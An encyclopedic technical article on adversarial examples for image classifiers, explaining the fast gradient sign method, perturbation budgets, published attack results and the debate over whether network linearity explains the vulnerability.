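# Signed-gradient adversarial examples: the one-step method, projected gradient attacks and perturbation generators

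## What an adversarial image is and how the change is limited

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer while a person would still give the original one. The most familiar cases are photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a picture of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after the attacker adds noise too faint to see. Speech recognisers, text models and malware detectors have the same weakness, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Images are convenient to attack because their values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can use calculus on them directly.

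Many attacks on image classifiers depend on the derivative of the model's error with respect to each value in the image. Some of the most widely used attacks keep only the sign of that derivative and discard its size.

### Images, scores and loss

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 × 32 pixels, so each one is a vector of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Below, "pixel value" means one of these numbers, so each pixel has three pixel values.

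A classifier takes the vector x and computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model's answer is the class with the highest. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model did on an image with true label y. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label:

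J(θ, x, y) = −ln p_y

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is about 0.41 if the true class is the one with probability 0.67, and about 2.4 if it is the one with probability 0.09.

Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, changes the image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. Both use a gradient, whose entries give the slope of the loss as each weight changes in training, or as each pixel value changes in an attack. The gradient used in an attack is called the input gradient and written ∇ₓJ. If its entry for a pixel value is 0.2, brightening that value by one grey level raises the loss by roughly 0.2/255, or 0.0008. This estimate is good only for small changes, because the slope changes as the image changes.

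The simplest classifier makes the difference between the two gradients plain. Suppose that the logits are z = Wx + b, with a weight matrix W and a constant vector b, and let e_y be the vector with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. Then:

- gradient with respect to the weights: (p − e_y)xᵀ
- gradient with respect to the input: Wᵀ(p − e_y)

The weight gradient and the input gradient both contain the error p − e_y, multiplied by the image in the first and by the weights in the second. In a deep network, both can be computed by backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, which works backwards from the loss layer by layer. Training doesn't require the derivative at the pixels, so an attacker gets it by continuing the computation one stage further. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step on one image.

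### Two measures of the size of a change

Without some limit, an attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. Let δ (delta) be the perturbation, the vector of changes that the attacker adds to x. Two measures of its size are in common use:

- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

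The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the maximum size of the change allowed. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each pixel value may move by up to eight of the 256 grey levels, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value by the full amount at once. With up to 17 options for each of its 3,072 values, a small CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. That is too many to try, so attackers use the gradient.

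A change that alters each of n values by the full ℓ∞ budget ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√n. For CIFAR-10, this is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. This is a maximum, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 252 can rise by only three levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 defended models, uses the standard benchmark budgets, and the table converts three of them to ℓ2 lengths. The row for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, assumes the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels.

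| Benchmark | Budget | Most that one pixel value can change | Greatest possible ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 grey levels | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 grey levels | 6.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 127 grey levels | 0.5 |

An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn one mid-grey value black or white, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids, but this uses nearly all of the allowed change. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value can move by only about 2.3 grey levels. Bunzel regards the ℓ2 limit as the weaker threat of the two CIFAR-10 settings, and defended models lose less of their ordinary accuracy under it.

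*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies limiting the change to each pixel value separately by the precision of the image format. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that, however many pixel values they touch. This argument does not cover a limit of 8/255, which is eight times the smallest step the format can record. Larger limits rest on the judgement that a person would still give the picture its old label, which depends on the data. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, and noted that people can still read such digits. The limit only approximates "looks the same", since a slight rotation can exceed it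 without changing what the picture shows.

### The attacker's problem

With a loss and a budget in hand, an attack becomes an optimisation problem:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The attacker tries to make the loss as large as possible while staying within the budget and keeping every pixel value valid. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates the solution with one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) with many small ones. For a deep network, neither is guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but one may also exist when an attack fails.

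The problem as written describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t beforehand and minimises J(θ, x + δ, t), which raises the probability of t until it exceeds that of every other label.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients. Few outsiders have that kind of access to a commercial system, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a model against the worst adversary it could face. An attacker without access can try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and submitting the altered image to the target in the hope that it errs too. Transfer attacks work often enough that hiding a model's weights is a poor defence on its own. *Adversarial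 Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "black-box attack" in its broader sense, for any attack by someone who can observe only the target's outputs.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. The robust figure means little unless both are given. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, because researchers testing their own defences had often overestimated how robust they were. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It therefore classifies about 9,360 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and AutoAttack finds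 a change that makes it misclassify about 1,830 of those. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the real figure, since a stronger attack might find more failures.

### The search of 2013

Attacks on trained classifiers are older than deep learning, and NIST dates work on evading spam filters to 2004. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes research first presented in 2013. The researchers used gradient descent to change malicious PDF files, within a maximum distance from the originals, so that support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and small neural networks failed to detect them.

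The term "adversarial examples" comes from a study of deep image classifiers in the same year. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did not set a budget. They chose the wrong label t in advance and looked for the smallest change that would produce it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where f(x) is the label that the network gives to x. The condition on the label is awkward to handle. A label flips from one class to another with nothing in between, so it offers no slope to follow. They therefore moved the condition into the quantity to minimise, using the loss as a smooth substitute:

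minimise c‖δ‖₂ + J(θ, x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the method with the squared length in place of the length. The constant c sets how heavily distance is penalised. A small c lets the optimiser make a large change and reach the target label easily, but a large c keeps it close to the original picture, and the label may never flip. Szegedy and colleagues used a line search, running the optimisation for a series of values of c to find the one that reached the target with the least distortion. For each value they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates the curvature of a function from its last few gradients to choose better steps than it could from the latest gradient alone. "Box-constrained" means that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. On a deep network the procedure finds an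 adversarial image near the original, but not necessarily the nearest one.

Szegedy and colleagues' search found an adversarial image for every network and every image they tried. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, which is the ℓ2 length of the change divided by √n, where n is the number of pixel values. For AlexNet it averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels. An ImageNet attack that changes every pixel value by today's limit of 4/255 has a distortion of 0.0157, well over twice as much.

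The networks were much more fragile to adversarial changes than to random noise. On MNIST, the adversarial changes had a distortion of around 0.06 for several of the networks, and the network under attack got every altered digit wrong. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left the digits barely legible, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random noise almost never points in a damaging direction.

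Some of the images built against one network also fooled networks with different numbers of layers or different starting weights, and even networks trained on a separate half of the data. An accident of one training run would not affect other networks in this way, so different networks probably share something that exposes them to the same perturbations. The finding did not show what they share.

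Szegedy and colleagues also tried to remedy the problem by training on the altered images with their correct labels, but the search for those images took too much computation. Every value of c requires its own L-BFGS run, and every step of a run requires at least one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ten values of c with twenty steps each would take at least 200 gradient computations for a single image, where ordinary training takes one. The images also become outdated, because each update to the weights produces a slightly different network with different weak points. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, describes such training with L-BFGS as almost impossible on large datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues also said that the computation required had limited experiments with this kind of training, and they proposed a replacement for the search that needs only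 one gradient per image.

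## One step along the sign of the gradient

The replacement is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Suppose the gradient entries for three pixel values are 0.2, −0.003 and 0.05. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM raises the first and third values by eight grey levels and lowers the second by eight. The loss is nearly 70 times as sensitive to the first value as to the second, but FGSM changes both by the same amount because the budget limits each pixel value separately.

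### Where the sign comes from

For a deep network, no formula gives the exact solution to the attacker's problem. The derivation therefore replaces the loss near x with a straight-line approximation, its first-order Taylor expansion. Writing g for the input gradient ∇ₓJ:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ limit, moving one pixel value does not use up any of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = +ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative, and in both cases it equals ε|gᵢ|. Hence:

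δ = ε · sign(g), with an estimated rise in loss of ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The size of gᵢ affects how much a pixel value contributes to the attack, but not how far the attacker should move it. A value with a slope of 0.003 contributes little, but moving it is free. (Goodfellow and colleagues describe the approximation as taken around the weights θ, but the formula requires an expansion around the image x, with θ fixed.)

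An ℓ2 limit, Σᵢ δᵢ² ≤ ε², changes the best step because it constrains the changes to all the pixel values together. Changing one value more leaves less room to change the others, so the best step makes larger changes where the slope is steeper. The sum Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ is the inner product of g and δ, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a fixed length of δ, the sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length ε.

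Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived both steps from one formula. For a limit on the ℓp norm, (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), the best change to each pixel value is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

At p = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives the rescaled gradient. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent shrinks to 0, so the bracket becomes 1 for every non-zero entry and only the sign is left. If an entry is zero, Lyu and colleagues take its sign to be 0, so that pixel value doesn't change. At p = 1, the whole budget goes to the pixel value with the steepest slope. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, list the same three solutions, but with a minus sign because they minimise instead of maximising.

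| What the budget limits | Best step for the linearised loss | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | ε · sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) | ±ε at the steepest entry, 0 elsewhere | ε‖g‖∞ |

The formulas are exact for the straight-line approximation but only approximate for the real loss. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the first two steps reach the true maximum to within an error of order ε². For small budgets, halving ε therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. The proof does not show that a budget of 8/255 is small in this sense for a particular network.

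Some researchers have objected to the sign function because it discards the relative sizes of the gradient's components. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes several replacements that keep this information, including a "fast gradient non-sign method". The objection fails for one small step under an ℓ∞ limit, because no other permitted step raises the linearised loss by more. It is stronger when the step is large or when the gradient comes from a surrogate model. The survey cites work in which attacks using rescaled gradients transferred to other models better than attacks using signed ones.

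### The procedure

An untargeted FGSM attack on one image goes as follows:

1. Pass the image x through the model and compute the loss for its true label y.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixel values to obtain g.
3. Replace each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign.
4. Multiply the result by ε and add it to x.
5. Clip the new image to the valid range, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.
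6. Pass the new image through the model and check whether the label is wrong.

The signed step is still optimal after clipping. Chan (2020), in lecture notes from Purdue University, includes the valid pixel range in the linearised problem, and the solution is the signed step followed by clipping. This is because each pixel value has its own permitted interval, and a linear function is highest at one end of an interval.

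The effect of clipping depends on the images. When Korotkova and Katrutsa ran FGSM on a linear classifier of MNIST digits, it altered an average of 476 of the 784 pixel values. On CIFAR-10 photographs it altered practically all 3,072, probably because most of an MNIST picture is blank, and a value of 0 cannot go any lower.

Computing the gradient is the only step that takes much computation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, say the method needs one call to backpropagation, whereas the L-BFGS search could easily need hundreds. They also point out that the method does not guarantee a wrong answer, so the last step is to check for one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the attack as "designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal".

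For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label t and subtracts the signed step, because the aim is now to lower that loss:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

The same three researchers, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, tested this form on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). The target was either a random class or the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. With the least likely class as the target, the model's accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% at a budget of two grey levels. This drop includes every wrong answer, so it does not show how often the model gave the target label.

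Kurakin and colleagues also tried other one-step attacks. One uses the model's own prediction instead of the true label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the label. This makes no difference when the model is right. Another makes the model less certain by raising the entropy of its predicted probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Two more use the gradient itself instead of its sign, rescaled to a fixed Euclidean length or a fixed largest entry. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey by Akhtar and Mian (2018), groups all such attacks as "one-step" or "one-shot" methods.

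### A classifier with four pixels

A model small enough to work through by hand makes the difference between the signed and rescaled steps visible. Logistic regression with two classes computes a score s = w·x + b and assigns the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A positive score therefore means the first class and a negative score the second. Take four grey pixels and these values:

- weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −3), with b = 0
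- image x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), which belongs to the first class

The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.9 = 0.15, so the model assigns the correct label a probability of 54%. The gradient of the loss is (p − 1)w, where p is that probability. Since p − 1 is negative, the gradient has signs (−, +, −, +), the opposite of the weights' signs. With ε = 0.1, FGSM produces the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4). Its score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the predicted label flips. The score dropped by 0.65, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 6.5.

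The table compares the signed step with two steps along the unsigned gradient. One is rescaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, and the other is rescaled to the same Euclidean length as the signed step.

| Step | Changes to the four pixels | Euclidean length | Drop in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, ε = 0.1 | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | −0.5 |
| Gradient, largest entry 0.1 | −0.067, +0.033, −0.017, +0.1 | 0.126 | 0.475 | −0.325 |
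| Gradient, length 0.2 | −0.106, +0.053, −0.026, +0.159 | 0.2 | 0.755 | −0.605 |

All three steps flip the label, but each kind of step is best only under its own limit. Of the two that respect the per-pixel limit, the signed step lowers the score more. It would flip the label with a limit of only 6/255, while the gradient rescaled to the same largest entry would need 9/255. The step in the last row lowers the score even more, but it changes the fourth pixel by 0.159, well over the limit of 0.1.

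For this kind of model, FGSM finds the true worst case. The loss for an image of the first class is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises whenever the score s falls, and the score is exactly linear in the pixel values. The change that lowers the score most therefore also raises the loss most, even though the loss is curved. The curvature only makes the straight-line approximation slightly inaccurate. In the example, it predicts a rise in loss of 0.30, and the actual rise is 0.35.

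The one-step method is not generally exact for linear models with three or more classes. Their input gradient, Wᵀ(p − e_y), mixes the weights for all the classes in proportions that depend on the probabilities, which change as the image changes. The best direction at the original image may therefore not remain the best further along the step.

### Why many small changes add up

The example had only four pixels, so each had to move by several grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for a linear score with n inputs and weights of average absolute value m, the signed step shifts the score by εmn. A larger picture has a larger n but the same budget ε, so for the same m the score shifts further.

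A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight has a size of only 0.001 and the budget is 8/255. A single pixel value can then shift the score by about 0.00003, but the signed step shifts it by

(8/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

If a two-class model gave the right answer a probability of 90%, this would reduce it to about 7%.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by the same eight grey levels, the picture changes just as much, but most of the contributions to the score cancel. Their sum averages zero and has a standard deviation of εm√n, or about 0.012. In the signed step the contributions add up, so its effect is √n times as large, here 388 times. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) calls this adding up the "brand mark of adversarial noise".

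The factor √n also appears when we measure the change by its Euclidean length. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that linear classifiers tolerate random noise larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √n. They offer this as an explanation for the gap Szegedy and colleagues had found in neural networks.

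An attacker also does not need full control over the direction of the change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the analysis to linear models with several classes and to perturbations that are partly random. If the attacker can combine only a random set of directions, equal in number to 1% of the image's dimensions, the change has to be only about ten times as long as the shortest one that would work if the attacker could choose any direction. This ratio does not depend on how many pixels the image has.

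Under the rule εmn, vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the weights stay the same size, and they usually get smaller as n grows. Before training, programmers normally set a network's weights at random, with a variance of 1/n for a unit with n inputs, so that its output does not grow with n. A typical weight is then proportional to 1/√n, and as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out, the shift grows as ε√n instead of εn. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the shift would be seven times as large. The attack's advantage over random noise is still a factor of √n, because smaller weights reduce the effects of both equally.

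Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the input gradients of many standard deep networks follow the same √n growth before training. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training, though stronger regularisation, such as a penalty on large gradients, weakened it. Their argument concerns the slope of the loss at the original image and does not establish whether deep networks stay close enough to linear over a whole step for this growth to explain FGSM's success.

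### The first results

The 2014 experiments tested models ranging from a two-class linear classifier to deep networks. The table gives the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on altered test images. The last column gives the average probability that each model assigned to its wrong answers, where they reported it.

| Data | Model | ε | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
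| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| MNIST | Softmax classifier without hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| MNIST | Multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model, for which the method is exact, misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. The perturbation was the pattern of signs of its weights, which a person would not recognise as related to a 3 or a 7. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. These deeper networks misclassified slightly fewer perturbed images than the softmax classifier did, but were much more confident in their errors.

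Averaging the predictions of several networks gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a group of twelve maxout networks from different random starting points. Even when they computed the gradient for only one member instead of the whole group, the group got 87.9% of the images wrong. The Boltzmann machine was also vulnerable, even though it is a generative model, which learns what the data look like as well as how to label them.

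The MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets are on different scales. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full pixel range. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to images that the researchers had preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation and does not convert directly into grey levels. Neither result is comparable with modern results at 8/255.

The paper's best-known picture shows a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels a gibbon after a signed step of 0.007. GoogLeNet converts images to real numbers, and on that scale 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so the change is invisible. This is only one photograph, so it does not show how often such a small step works.

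### Larger steps add little

Kurakin and colleagues reported error rates for ImageNet two years later. FGSM made Inception v3 misclassify 63–69% of images for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels, so the budget mattered surprisingly little. These rates include images the model misclassified without an attack, which were a little under a quarter of all images. The table shows accuracy under FGSM for a copy of Inception v3 after 90,000 training steps, and for two CIFAR-10 models that Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked in 2025. One is a ResNet-56, a convolutional network, and the other is a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

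| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% | – | – |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | – | – | 50.7% | 41.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | – | – | 22.6% | 16.0% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The first two grey levels of perturbation lower Inception v3's accuracy by 36 percentage points, and the next fourteen lower it by only four more. The vision transformer's accuracy also levels off, but random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so it can't fall much further. Inception v3 chooses among 1,000 classes, and its accuracy is still far above the 0.1% that random guessing would score.

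A linear model behaves quite differently, and its accuracy falls without a plateau as ε grows. Korotkova and Katrutsa also attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits. Its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.6% at ε = 0.01, 16.6% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.1.

Inception's plateau suggests that the straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate within a few grey levels. The gradient gives the slope only at the original image, and some of its signs are wrong further away. FGSM cannot correct them because it always takes the full step, so it can become weaker as the budget grows. In the targeted test on Inception v3, accuracy was 27.2% at both four and eight grey levels but rose to 29.5% at sixteen. The best possible attack would never become weaker, because a budget of 16/255 permits every change that a budget of 4/255 permits.

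Accuracy collapses at very large budgets because the noise destroys the content of the images. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, accuracy stayed roughly constant up to a budget of 32 grey levels and then fell almost to zero at 128. At that budget people could not recognise the images either, so the images no longer count as adversarial examples.

Comparisons with attacks that take several smaller steps support this explanation. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM's perturbations with those from seven steps of PGD. The two are similar when the budget ε is small, but as ε grows they diverge and FGSM raises the loss less than PGD does. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, or about 15 grey levels.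 The model still classified 18.72% of the images correctly under FGSM but none under PGD, so every image it classified correctly under FGSM also had an adversarial example within the budget.

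## Does linearity explain why one step works?

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss. For Inception v3, that approximation seems to fail within a few grey levels, yet one step makes the network misclassify most images. When Goodfellow and colleagues published the method, they argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. One version held that misclassified inputs are rare but lie close to every image, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that vulnerability doesn't require nonlinearity. A linear score with thousands of inputs is vulnerable because many small changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the score, and designers build networks from nearly linear components because these are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU),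 for example, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight lines.

The linearity hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that a network's scores change steadily enough along the signed direction for one step to reach a wrong answer. The second is that linearity causes the network's vulnerability. Some of the evidence supports the first claim but counts against the second.

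### The evidence from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues moved one picture of a handwritten 4 back and forth along the signed-gradient direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. Each logit followed a series of straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore occupy broad regions rather than small pockets, at least along this line. The straight segments are weaker evidence for the linear explanation, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. The plot adds only that the segments are long enough to see for this one digit.

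The hypothesis would also explain why different networks make the same mistakes, since they would all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, the researchers took adversarial digits computed for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a softmax classifier without hidden layers, which is linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near a stored prototype of each class. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

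The gap of 30 percentage points supports the hypothesis. But the 54% agreement with the RBF network, which is not linear, also needs explaining, because guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network must itself behave partly linearly. Another possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so any classifier that misclassifies a 4 is more likely to label it 9 than 0. Goodfellow and colleagues also acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the maxout network's mistakes.

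The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits but, unlike the maxout network, did so with low confidence, averaging 1.2% compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Given random Gaussian noise, the maxout network assigned a probability above 50% to some digit in 98.35% of cases, the softmax classifier in 59.8% and the RBF network in none. This is what one would expect if linear scores keep growing with distance from the training data. However, the shallow RBF network generalised poorly, and every deeper model with enough curvature to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

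The failure of the twelve-network group counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, and the Boltzmann machine's failure counts against the idea that they arise because classifiers never learn what digits look like. But the Boltzmann machine was only one generative model, and Goodfellow and colleagues left open whether another kind might do better.

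### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every switch on the straight line between two images. If a first-layer unit's input is q at one end of the line and r at the other, with opposite signs, it crosses zero at a fraction q/(q − r) of the way. Sorting these crossings divides the line into pieces on which the first layer is linear. Repeating the calculation on each piece for each later layer gives the exact linear pieces of the whole network.

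They applied this to lines running from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. The line between each pair of images had many linear pieces, not the single piece it would have if both images lay in one linear region. For a normally trained network, the line typically had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction. For about a quarter of the images, the FGSM line had no more pieces than the random one.

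This refutes the strictest form of the hypothesis, but Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that FGSM can work without a single linear region. A curve made of a thousand short straight pieces can still be almost straight. They therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average difference of more than 250%, which they took as further evidence against the linear explanation.

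However, the comparison uses the whole gradient, while the success of the step depends only on the slope along the step. If the gradient gains a component at right angles to the step that is 2.5 times the gradient's original length, the gradient changes by 250% but the slope along the step stays the same. A gradient that grows to 3.5 times its length without turning also changes by 250%, and this makes the attack stronger. The measurement therefore rules out a network that is close to linear in every direction around the image, but it does not rule out one whose loss rises fairly steadily along the signed direction.

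They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than normally trained ones over the same distance. This is harder to reconcile with the claim about the network, because if too much linearity caused vulnerability, the most robust networks should be the least linear. A possible explanation is that the one-step attack's predicted rise in loss, ε‖g‖₁, depends on how steep the loss is. Linearity makes a steep slope easy to exploit, but a loss can be both linear and nearly flat.

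In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a many-step attack from random starting points around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Some of the adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Under a linear approximation, these perturbations would lower the loss, so they can succeed only if the loss is curved. Larger perturbations also aligned less closely with the gradient. Linearity therefore cannot explain every adversarial example within the budget, but it remains a plausible explanation for the ones that FGSM finds, because FGSM's perturbations by construction have a positive inner product with the gradient.

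### Proofs for random networks

High-dimensional geometry gives another reason to expect adversarial examples. If two classes each cover a fixed share of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lies close to the boundary between them. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that this explains why adversarial examples are common but not why they are so easy to find. They prove that one step along the gradient is enough to find one for networks with random weights.

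Their simplest case is a network with d inputs, m hidden units and one output, whose sign gives the class:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

Here σ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. The entries of each wᵢ are random with variance 1/d, the aᵢ are random with variance 1/m, and the image x has length √d. The output and the length of its gradient are then both typically around 1, whatever the number of inputs. If the output changes steadily along the gradient, a step of small constant length can therefore reverse the output's sign. This step becomes smaller relative to the image as d grows. A step of length 1 is 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image, for which √d is about 55, and 0.26% of the length of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

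The hard part is proving that the output changes steadily, because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. Montanari and Wu split the weights into a part that fixes the direction of the gradient and an independent remainder, and calculate how the output behaves after the step. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in a whole neighbourhood of the image, but theirs only has to establish this along the gradient, which is enough for a one-step attack.

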